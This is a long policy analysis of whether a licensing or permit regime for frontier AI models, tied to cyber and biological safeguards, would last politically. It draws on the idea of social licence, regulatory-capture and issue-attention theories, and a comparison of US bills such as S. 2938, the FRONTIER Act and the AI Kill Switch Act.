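# Whether a permit to operate for frontier AI, tied to cyber and biological safeguards, could last politically

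## What a permit to operate for frontier AI would mean

A permit to operate for frontier AI would be a legal permission that a company must hold before it trains, runs or releases a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The government would attach conditions to the permit and could suspend it if the company stopped meeting them. Airlines, drug makers, banks and power stations already work under rules of this kind. The idea of licensing AI reached the US Congress in 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, quoted that request in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) to argue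 against it. Like Altman, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told the Senate that the country needed a licensing regime, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval rules for AI might work.

The case for a permit rests mainly on the danger that criminals could use a model to find flaws in software, or that someone could use its explanations of laboratory work to make a pathogen. Developers try to prevent both by having the model refuse certain requests, filtering for misuse, checking who users are, and guarding the model's files against theft. Many of these safeguards are currently voluntary, and a permit would make them a condition of doing business.

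### Two claims and a remedy

The argument for a permit is that people will accept advanced AI only if they can see how it benefits them and have credible protection from cyber and biological attack. On this view, a company's word is not enough to make that protection credible, so the state should write the safeguards into a permit and enforce them.

Different people have proposed parts of a permit to operate. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, called for mandatory vetting to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release. Sexton conceded that the catastrophes were still theoretical in August 2026 but said the capabilities were already real, especially in cyber. A month later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency,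 similarly argued that voluntary commitments are a start but that security will require enforceable standards and independent oversight. The companies describe the trade-off in much the same way. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, sets scientific and economic gains beside the risks of cyber offence and biological misuse in its opening paragraph.

A permit would address only one of the two claims. A licensing agency cannot make AI useful to a nurse, and a permit tied to cyber and biological safeguards would not affect jobs or electricity bills. Altman admitted in November 2026 that the industry's pitch to the public had missed the mark, and the public anger he was acknowledging was about data centres, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers* (2026). A permit regime could therefore do everything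 its designers wanted and the public could still turn against AI. The "only if" may also be too strong, since people tolerate many industries they neither like nor trust.

### Social permission

Mining companies had to think about this problem thirty years ago. In March 1997 Jim Cooney, an executive at the mining company Placer Dome, told a World Bank meeting that a legal licence from the government was not enough. *The social license to operate* (2019) traces the industry's use of the phrase to that meeting. *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* (2026) presents evidence that the expression is older than both of its usual candidates for an origin, Cooney's remark and Henson Moore's use of it in late 1996. The paper defines a social licence as the approval that a project or company has from local communities, the people it affects and others with a stake in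 it.

The term "social licence" began inside the mining industry, as Cooney (2017) pointed out in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, though opponents of mines now invoke it as if it were a principle of civil society. The companies had a practical reason to think about it. Owen and Kemp, who study the history of the idea, describe an industry whose products were in strong demand but which was so unpopular that public outrage threatened its hold on mine sites around the world.

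Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has made the same point about AI, using the term "social permission". In a December 2025 interview, he said the industry had to earn permission to consume energy (*Microsoft's Nadella*, 2025). At the World Economic Forum in Davos the next month, he warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission to take something like energy" unless AI improved health, education, public services and business (Windows Central, *Satya Nadella says Microsoft could lose "social permission" to burn electricity*). He also told the Davos audience that the AI boom would prove to be a bubble unless its benefits were "much more evenly spread" (The Irish Times, *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns*).

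In June 2026 he returned to the theme twice. In an essay posted on 14 June, he wrote that there was "no societal permission" for an AI future that hollows out whole industries. IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future* reported that the essay had more than 28 million views. He also told the *Wall Street Journal* that companies could not announce the end of white-collar work, add that AI "could even be a weapon", and then ask for all the power to run their data centres. Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* quotes him as saying in the interview that they now had to do the hard work of "earning the social permission".

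Nearly all of this concerns benefits and who gets them. The weapon remark comes closest to the claim about safeguards. Nadella addressed safety more directly in October, when he said that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend, "seems elusive", and that companies needed security and monitoring outside the model. But the measures that *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks* (Quasim, 2026) reports from that interview are ones that companies apply themselves. Other people have taken the step from social permission to a legal permit, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who echoed Altman's call for licensing in 2023.

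A company may hold every government permit for a plant and still fail to open it because the neighbours sue, block the road or help elect a government that is on their side. Cooney described a two-track process, with a government permit on one track and the support of local communities and their allies on the other, and said that energy companies without that support could get stuck in legal challenges and be unable to start digging. CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada* reported the remark when Canadian pipeline companies were facing this problem. Local opposition can also close a site that is already operating. *Earning a social licence to operate* (Joyce and Thomson, 2000) gives the example of the Bougainville copper mine in Papua New Guinea, which social conflict forced to close.

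Chatbots are the opposite case. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 without a licence, and enormous numbers of people used it. Such wide use is weaker evidence of social permission than it looks. Mining companies discovered that people who bought their metal could still dislike the mines, and someone who uses a chatbot at work can similarly oppose a new data centre.

A legislature can issue a permit, but it can only hope that the permit helps to produce social permission. For that to happen, people would have to know that the permit exists and believe the agency behind it.

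### From disclosure to a ban

Governments have milder tools than a permit, and one harsher. The important difference between them is what happens when the government does nothing.

| Instrument | What the developer has to do | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or file facts about its models and safety practices | The model goes out |
| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities when something has gone wrong | The model stays in use |
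| Audit | Let an outsider check its practices against a standard | The model stays in use |
| Testing before release | Run tests, or submit to them, and hand over the results | The model goes out once the tests are over |
| Permit | Satisfy the regulator that it meets the conditions | The model stays off the market |
| Ban | Stop | The model stays off the market |

Under the first four, a company may operate unless somebody intervenes, whereas under a permit system the law forbids it to operate until somebody agrees. Wheeler's Brookings essay calls a licence "an act of exclusion" for this reason. It also uses "permit to operate" in passing for what an excluded party lacks, though the phrase is an ordinary description rather than a coined term.

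The reversal changes who has to produce the evidence and who is harmed by delay. An understaffed agency that only runs tests will miss problems, which puts the public at risk, while one that issues permits will hold up products, which gives companies every reason to complain to Congress. The details of a law can also undo the reversal. A law that gives the regulator ninety days to respond and treats silence as consent creates a veto rather than a permit, and an understaffed agency will approve models by default. Conversely, the kind of vetting Sexton wants is effectively a permit if a model that fails may not be released.

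The case for a permit rather than a milder instrument depends on harms that no later penalty could repair. A fine cannot undo an epidemic, or recall the copies of an open-weight model after a company has published its trained parameters for anyone with suitable hardware to download, run and alter. Where the possible damage is smaller, milder instruments look adequate and are much cheaper.

Wheeler had two objections. One was that licences enrich the firms that already hold them, as he had seen at the FCC, where spectrum licences created something close to monopolies. Radio spectrum is scarce, so the FCC must turn applicants away, whereas a safety permit needs no limit on the number of holders. The cost of applying would still favour large companies, though. His other objection was that capable models are available free of charge, so "pirate AI" would appear alongside the licensed kind, like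 the pirate radio station the FCC once traced to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. A permit for frontier models deliberately exempts weaker ones, so the force of this objection depends on how soon the free models gain the abilities that worried the legislature.

### Company, model, training run or release

A banking licence applies to the bank and a drug approval to the drug, but an AI permit could apply to at least four different things. People who say they favour "licensing AI" often have different ones in mind.

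If the licence were for the company, the regulator would assess whether the company is fit to do this work at all. The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023 leaned towards this approach. *Certified Safe* quotes it as requiring licensed developers to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The regulator would not have to examine every update, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

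Licensing each model means examining the source of the danger directly. But developers retrain their models, attach new tools to them and adjust the filters around them, which makes it hard to decide when a model counts as new. Many safeguards also sit outside the model, so the same model may be safe enough in one product but not in another.

A permit for a training run would be issued before there is a model to test, so its conditions would have to cover what the developer can show in advance, such as protection against theft and a plan for what to do if the model turns out more capable than expected. The amount of computing power would probably determine which runs need a permit. There are precedents in the United States, which requires a special certificate for flying experimental aircraft and makes most laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens register with the government and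 admit inspectors.

Release is the most familiar point of control, but by then staff may have used the model inside the company for months, and a thief may have copied it. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards have to cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. For an open-weight model, though, release is the last chance for a permit to have any effect.

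ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a wider scheme that would also require separate licences for firms that supply computing power and for applications that run on licensed models. A narrower and more likely scheme would license the AI company and require strict security during training and approval for each major release.

### The life of a permit

Suppose a developer has trained a model. Its capability evaluations, which test what the model can do setting aside its safeguards, show that it can break into a defended network. They also show that novices plan a laboratory procedure better with the model than with a search engine and textbooks, a gain researchers call uplift.

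To apply, the developer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator then looks for flaws in it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that governments could use such arguments to assess compliance with future regulation. For the biological risk, the main claim might be that a novice who uses the public service gets no meaningful help towards a weapon. The developer would support this with evidence that the filters catch the relevant requests, that skilled testers spent a stated number of hours trying to get past them and failed, and that an outsider could not steal the model and run it without filters.

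If the regulator is satisfied, it can make the assumptions in the safety case conditions of the permit. If the safety case relies on a filter, the developer must keep the filter running. If the developer promised that only verified security professionals would get the strongest hacking tools, it must verify them. The regulator then monitors the model through incident reports, audits and fresh tests, because the assumptions can stop being true. Someone might find a wording that gets past the refusals, or a new tool might give the model an ability it lacked when the regulator approved it.

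Suspension is the hardest stage. By the time a serious flaw comes to light, hospitals, banks and software firms may depend on the model, and shutting it down would harm them first. A regulator whose only option is a shutdown will hesitate to order one. Smaller steps would help, such as disabling one capability or limiting access to verified users until the developer repairs the safeguard. The permit lapses at renewal unless the developer argues its case again, so each renewal gives the regulator a chance to tighten the conditions and the company a chance to ask for looser ones.

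A country can have some of these stages without the rest. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance capacity, separately assesses approval rules, required risk mitigation and arrangements for suspension. It also checks for records of actual intervention, which are useful because a suspension power that no regulator has ever used is hard to distinguish from having no such power.

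### Four tests of durability

A permit regime is politically durable if it survives and its requirements are still enforced. A change of government is the obvious threat. A new administration can repeal the law, but it can also weaken enforcement without a vote on the permit itself, by leaving the agency's posts empty, cutting its budget or approving every application.

Years without an incident weaken a permit regime more slowly. The burden of applying for a permit stays visible, but nobody can easily show whether attacks did not happen because the safeguards worked or because the danger was smaller than people feared.

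A serious accident will sometimes help a permit system last, but it can also threaten it, because the government takes part in the decision to let a model operate. If a model with a permit contributes to a disaster, the agency that approved it shares the blame. Legislators may then strengthen the agency, replace it, or lose faith in permits and demand a ban.

The remaining test is pressure from the licence holders, who have money, a lasting interest in the rules, and more knowledge of the technology than the regulator has. They may not want the permit abolished, because it keeps competitors out, but they have reason to want weaker conditions. They will get them if the agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, which is known as regulatory capture.

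A regime can fail this test and still survive. The FCC oversees more than three million licences. According to Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, broadcast licences once carried expectations about diversity of voices, competition and fairness, but the industry gradually got the government to weaken or drop them. The licences survived and served their holders well. Wheeler was well placed to see this happen, though his essay argues against licensing AI. Broadcast licensing would look like a success if judged only by its years in force. Better measures for an AI permit would be how often the regulator refuses an application, imposes a condition the company did not want or suspends a permit, and whether it still does so after ten years.

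## Theories of why some regulation lasts

American broadcasters still need licences, but most of the public duties that once came with them are gone. Political scientists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about why some regulation survives in this weakened form while other rules stay strict or disappear. Their theories differ on who is responsible: the regulated companies, the legislators who wrote the rules, the agency's staff, or groups that formed around the rules later.

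### Who pays and who gains

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, sorted policies by whether many people or a few bear the cost, and whether many or a few get the benefit. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains each of the four resulting combinations, and *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) lists Wilson's names for the four kinds of politics.

| | Many people gain | A few gain |
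|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics (social security) | Client politics (a subsidy for one product) |
| **A few pay** | Entrepreneurial politics (car safety rules) | Interest-group politics (labour and management fighting over unfair practices) |

An AI permit, as its supporters describe it, belongs with the car safety rules. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five developers each pay $50 million a year to meet the permit's conditions, or $250 million in total. In return, 260 million adults each get protection worth $1 a year, or $260 million, so the country comes out $10 million ahead. A developer that could raise its chance of escaping the conditions by ten percentage points would recover the cost of a $5 million lobbying campaign within a year. An adult who writes one letter to Congress spends more than the protection is worth to them. If every adult gave a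 cent, a campaign for the permit would have $2.6 million, but few will give, because they get the same protection either way.

People may stay silent even when speaking up together would benefit them all. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) show this with a model in which two poor citizens face a wealthy opponent. Winning is worth 9 to each poor citizen, and lobbying costs each one who does it 5. A citizen who lobbies alone can expect half the prize, 4.5, which is less than the cost. If both lobby, each can expect two-thirds of the prize, 6, which is more than the cost. Neither lobbies, because each considers only their own gain from doing so.

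In the early 1970s Congress passed air and water laws that cost American industry a great deal. Their passage contradicted the standard prediction, discussed by the Boston College political scientist Melnick, that people who want clean air will lose to the few companies that have to pay for it.

Wilson, in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, attributed the exceptions to unusual circumstances: a crisis, a scandal, a huge majority, a vigorous president or the support of the media. These give a campaigner or politician, the "entrepreneur" of the grid, a chance to rouse an unorganised public. Doing so takes moral appeals, which lead Congress to grant sweeping powers or set very exacting standards. The resulting law is hard to repeal because repeal requires new legislation, which faces the same obstacles as the original law and is also opposed by the agency and its allies.

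### When the permit keeps rivals out

If the permit is so expensive that no sixth company enters the market, the five developers can charge more, and each earns an extra $80 million a year. Their customers pay the total of $400 million, about $1.54 per adult. The last row of the table also assumes that the developers have persuaded the regulator to accept safeguards that cost each developer only $10 million and are worth only 20 cents to each adult.

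| Invented design | Each developer, per year | Each adult, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Strict permit, open market | Loses $50 million | Gains $1.00 |
| Strict permit, rivals shut out | Gains $30 million | Loses $0.54 |
| Weak permit, rivals shut out | Gains $70 million | Loses $1.34 |

Once the permit shuts out rivals, repeal would cost each developer $30 million a year, so the companies that fought it have become its defenders. But weaker conditions would bring each of them another $40 million. Their best course is to support the permit and work on its terms, which is how capture happens without anyone being bribed. The adults are now losing money, but so little each that they still have no reason to organise. A study of total costs and benefits could miss the change completely: moving from the first row to the second leaves the national gain at $10 million, because the $400 million only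 passes from customers to developers. (The excluded rivals' losses would reduce it.)

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is run mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that companies prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new entrants who would share it. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew greatly. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on Stigler's article that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now treat the two as inseparable.

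A permit can shut out rivals even if nobody intends it to. A $50 million compliance bill is 1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion, and half for one with $100 million. Wilson described a small bakery that cannot afford the equipment and paperwork the rules require and has to sell to a big one. The economist Sam Peltzman made the same point about the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to leave the business, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

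Stigler's "as a rule" goes too far, though. An essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and Stigler conceded that his statistics on which occupations obtained licensing laws were not robust. DeLong reports that Wilson's 1980 book of agency case studies found capture theory much too simple. Industry backing did not save regulation even in Stigler's own examples, airlines and trucking. Between 1978 and 1980 Congress opened both industries to new competitors over the objections of most carriers, and it later closed the agencies that regulated them.

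In the same article, Stigler found that occupations employed mainly by businesses were less likely to have licensing laws, because employers could organise against the laws. This is a reason to expect resistance to a captured AI permit, since banks, hospitals and software firms buy a lot of AI and would notice if the permit raised the price.

### What happens after the law passes

While Wilson and Stigler mostly ask who wants a law, the economist Anthony Downs asked how long the public goes on caring. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages: experts worry about a problem that the public ignores; a dramatic event causes alarm and brief confidence that government can solve it; people realise what a solution would cost; interest declines; and the problem enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. But Downs wrote that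 agencies founded during the alarm "almost always persist", so the last stage is better than the first.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this on 2,071 foundings, closures and replacements of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In the five policy areas where they could compare the decades before and after a peak in the 1940s or 1960s, these changes were on average 66 per cent more frequent afterwards. That only partly supports Downs on persistence, because an agency can survive several reorganisations and enforce very little. Downs's own example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, was created for the War on Poverty and was still running when he wrote. A determined president then cut its programmes, Congress replaced it in 1975, and the replacement closed six years later.

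Public support can also outlast public attention. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that support for protecting the environment had held up, even though Americans had largely stopped naming pollution as one of the country's biggest problems. Politicians may therefore be wrong to assume that the public will accept repeal once it stops talking about an issue.

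Terry Moe, a political scientist, thought that agencies' problems start when legislators design them. "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," he wrote in his 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*. A bill usually needs votes from people who dislike it, and in return they demand procedures, reviews and divided authority that will slow the agency down. Its supporters also weaken the agency, because they know they will lose power some day and write detailed instructions into the law to bind their successors. For an AI permit, opponents might insist on automatic approval if the agency misses a deadline, while supporters might write this year's capability tests into the statute, and the agency could not later change either provision on its own.

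Eric Patashnik studied what happened to reforms after Congress passed them. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, explains that these were reforms that benefit the general public without help from powerful interest groups. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argued that reforms last when they break up the old alliance around a policy and give new groups a reason to defend the change. One failure was a 1988 expansion of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, it charged them premiums before the benefits began, and they protested until Congress repealed it. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, ask analysts to check in advance whether a policy will build support for itself or undermine it.

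An AI permit has the same awkward timing as the Medicare law. Developers pay immediately, while the public's benefit is an attack that does not happen. But other groups could acquire a stake in keeping the permit. Testing companies would lose business if it were repealed. Insurers might base premiums on it, and hospitals might refuse to buy models without it. Leicht (2026), in *Locked Down*, similarly wants outside evaluators to grow quickly, because the government will find it harder to make AI oversight secret if those evaluators become better at testing than the intelligence agencies.

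Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of American drug regulation, argues that a regulator's power comes largely from what its audiences believe about its competence and resolve. Companies that expect a capable agency to refuse bad applications prepare better ones. Politicians who want to overrule it have to explain why they know better than its scientists. Reputation also makes regulators cautious. Wilson found, in DeLong's summary, that officials fear catastrophe and, almost as much, ridicule. The US workplace safety agency got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats, and for a booklet warning farmers about slipping on manure, than for any of its important decisions. To a drug regulator, catastrophe means approving something harmful, while patients who die waiting for a good drug attract less notice.

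### Predictions for an AI permit

After a change of government, Wilson's theory makes outright repeal unlikely, since the new majority would have to pass another law. Moe's theory makes neglect likely, because an agency with weak powers and cumbersome procedures is easy to underfund. Stigler would expect the party in power to matter less than whether the permit still benefits its holders. In Carpenter's theory, the agency can defend itself only once it has a record, so a permit would be most exposed if the government changed in the permit's first few years. Those years also matter in Patashnik's theory, because insurers, testers and buyers need time to build their business around the permit. Downs's cycle has little to do with parties, and the danger it implies is that the election comes after the public has lost interest.

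Downs expects the agency to survive quiet years but lose support. Wilson's grid suggests a more worrying outcome if we apply an objection from Gustavsson, who asked whether costs should be measured from a world with no policy or from the policy already in force. He noted that Swedes saw a cut in a high tax rate as a favour to a few at everyone's expense, although the tax itself took from those few. Similarly, after ten years of AI permits, a proposal to relax them would give five developers a large gain and spread a small added risk over everybody. Wilson calls this client politics. It usually attracts little notice, which suits the companies in Stigler's theory and any opponents who gained a say in procedure through the bargains Moe describes. Patashnik would look for somebody else with enough at stake to object. An agency of the kind Carpenter describes could help itself by publishing the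 flaws it has found and made developers fix, since people can see those even when there are no visible attacks.

A serious accident would create another opportunity to regulate, as Wilson described, and return the public to the alarmed stage of Downs's cycle. Both theories suggest that stricter rules would follow. In Carpenter's theory, the result would depend on blame. An agency that had warned about the model would gain authority, while one that had approved it without conditions could lose its standing. Stigler's theory suggests that established developers could use the alarm to make it harder for newcomers to enter the market. Moe's theory suggests that the emergency law would contain new concessions to opponents. In Patashnik's, the law's survival would depend on whether its supporters were still organised once the alarm had passed.

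These theories disagree most about pressure from the industry. Stigler would take companies' support for a permit as a sign that it serves them, while Patashnik argues that companies that have invested in a reform help keep it alive. Both can be right about whether the permit lasts, but they differ on whether its safeguards last with it. Carpenter suggests that companies have a reason to want a demanding regulator, because its approval reassures their customers. Moe and Wilson expect companies to keep fighting over procedure, and Downs would expect them to win more of those fights when the public isn't paying attention.

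Developers would defend the safeguards only if cutting them cost more in lost customers, higher insurance premiums or legal liability than it saved. If they gained only protection from rivals, they would defend the permit and let the safeguards go. A company's general praise for licensing is therefore poor evidence that it would defend the safeguards. Its reaction when the regulator offers to relax the conditions for everyone would be better evidence.

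### Limits of the theories

Most of these theories came from American cases, and Wilson's argument about repeal depends on the separation of powers. A government with a secure majority in a parliamentary system can undo a law much faster. Gustavsson also wondered why very large transfers of money produced so little political conflict in Sweden, something the American theories did not readily explain.

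The theories also explain past outcomes better than they predict new ones. A historian can nearly always find a group that benefited from a regime that lasted, or a group that did not organise when one failed. Predicting from Wilson's grid requires knowing beforehand who will bear the costs and who will benefit, and the legal scholar Peter Schuck objected, as DeLong notes, that often nobody knows. The worked example hides this difficulty by using a one-dollar benefit. The real benefit of a permit might be a small reduction in the chance of an epidemic, for which nobody has a reliable figure. The cost is also uncertain. A $50 million safeguard requirement adds only $10 million to the spending of a developer that would have spent $40 million anyway, and that developer might welcome a rule that makes its competitors spend as much.

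The theorists also did not have in mind a technology that changes within months. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) warns that regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect, and gives the example of a 1992 law on home audio recording that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. An AI permit could keep its agency, budget and supporters even after the abilities it tested for no longer mattered.

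Governments also have a stronger interest of their own in AI than they had in trucking. Leicht expects security officials to impose excessive controls, soften them after protests and then keep them in place. Developers would accept the controls because they depend on the government's goodwill. If so, an AI permit might last mainly because the government wanted the power to decide who gets the strongest models, regardless of what the public or the industry thought of it.

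## What the written proposals would require

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring AI developers to have a licence in 2023. The bill they introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing but would not require a licence. Most federal proposals written since then would likewise let the government examine a model, and in some cases stop it, without requiring the company to get approval first.

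### Testing and intervention

Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Developers would have to hand over whatever the department asked for, including code, training data and the model's parameters. Nobody could deploy a system without complying, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a summary from a bill-tracking site. But developers comply by taking part, and the summary mentions no pass mark, so a company could apparently release a model even after an alarming result. The department would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on standards or licensing, so a permit could come later. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a writer for the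 Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the bill as an institutional foundation for such oversight.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk and admit outside auditors every six months, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). Developers could release a new model as soon as they published a report on it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

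In July the two representatives followed the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9925. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each release and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the department. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator that assesses its safeguards at least every six months.

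Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license these evaluators but not the AI companies. The registration rule looks more like a permit to operate, because a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current filing. But the filing contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that ignored the rule would owe $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company spending billions.

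If an evaluator found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about it. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even if the developer was still training it or using it only internally.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Lieu and Moran, focuses on ways to intervene. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut a model down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. Regulators could throttle the model's abilities, limit access, suspend it or order a complete shutdown.

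The two companies that have published detailed proposals would give officials less power. In its June blueprint, OpenAI accepts a requirement that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could deploy the model without penalty. Moe's theory predicts clauses like this one, which would let a legislator defeat the requirement by cutting CAISI's budget.

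Anthropic's bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October, would rely on outside evaluators who could certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim did find the bill better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

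| Proposal | What it covers | Who decides | Who has to show what | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Systems above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department runs the tests | Developer shows that it has taken part | A developer that has complied may deploy |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers above $500 million in revenue | Developer, subject to audits | Developer shows auditors its practices | The model goes out |
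| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for richer developers | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary shows an imminent catastrophic risk | The model goes out, and any suspension lapses |
| AI Kill Switch Act | "Covered" companies | Regulators | Regulators judge how severe a threat is | The model stays in use |
| OpenAI blueprint | The most capable models | Developer, after CAISI's evaluation | CAISI reports its findings | The model goes out after the deadline |
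| Anthropic bill | In the framework behind it, 10²⁵ operations plus a revenue or spending test | Federal court | Commerce Department shows an imminent catastrophic risk | The model goes out |
| Third Way memo | Models defined by training volume and capability | CAISI or licensed private evaluators | The model has to pass a safety review | The model waits |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Systems with dangerous cyber, chemical or biological abilities | Independent testers examine the system | The system has to go through testing | The system waits |

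The bills also differ in their penalties for violations, how a company can appeal and when the rules expire. A dash marks a term missing from the published accounts.

| Proposal | Penalty | Appeal | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | – | Seven years, unless Congress renews the programme |
| Great American AI Act draft | Up to $1 million per violation per day | – | Three years for its bar on state laws |
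| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order; up to ten years in prison for wilful defiance | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then the federal courts in Washington | None for the Act; emergency orders lapse after 45 or 90 days |
| Anthropic bill | – | A court decides from the start | – |

The three-year limit comes from Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. OpenAI's blueprint and the Third Way memo are outlines that don't specify fines, appeals or end dates. The seven-year limit in S. 2938 would make it less politically durable, because opponents would only have to block a renewal, whereas opponents of the FRONTIER Act would have to pass a repeal.

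### Proposals that amount to a permit

The Third Way memo would keep a model that fails review off the market, so it proposes a permit without calling it one. Sexton would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first, and would put time limits on any decision to block one. CAISI or private evaluators could do the review, though Sexton thinks CAISI needs at least $100 million a year, up from $15 million. He objects that neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

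The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a similar proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing of dangerous systems before anyone used or deployed them, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The group had already called for licensing in *Vision into Action*, its 2024 recommendations to the Senate, which would require developers to prove their systems fit for release.

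An earlier model bill from the Center for AI Policy used the word "permit." As the writer Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *RTFB*, the bill sorted systems by level of concern. Low-concern systems would face no restrictions, developers would check medium-concern systems monthly for new abilities, and high-concern systems would need permits.

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office goes further. It describes a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules for reviewing models. A slow agency would then delay all frontier development, not just one product, which gives the industry strong reason to fight the bill and the bill's supporters little reason to hurry.

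### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters more than the size of the fines because it determines what happens when evaluators disagree. Suppose some think a model would give a novice real help in making a pathogen, while others think it adds little to what a textbook offers. Under a permit, the model stays off the market because the developer has to show that it is safe enough and cannot settle the dispute. The Anthropic bill would leave the same model on sale, since the Commerce Department would have to show a court that the danger is imminent and could not settle the dispute either.

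Disagreements like this will be common, even with good access. METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, spent October 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A government lawyer would usually know less than METR did, because the developer holds the test results, the usage records and the model.

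The FRONTIER Act also puts the burden on the government, but a much lighter one than the Anthropic bill does. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, effective as soon as the company received it. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. It could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days after that and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed on new findings. A judge could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and the model would stay suspended during the review unless the judge ruled otherwise.

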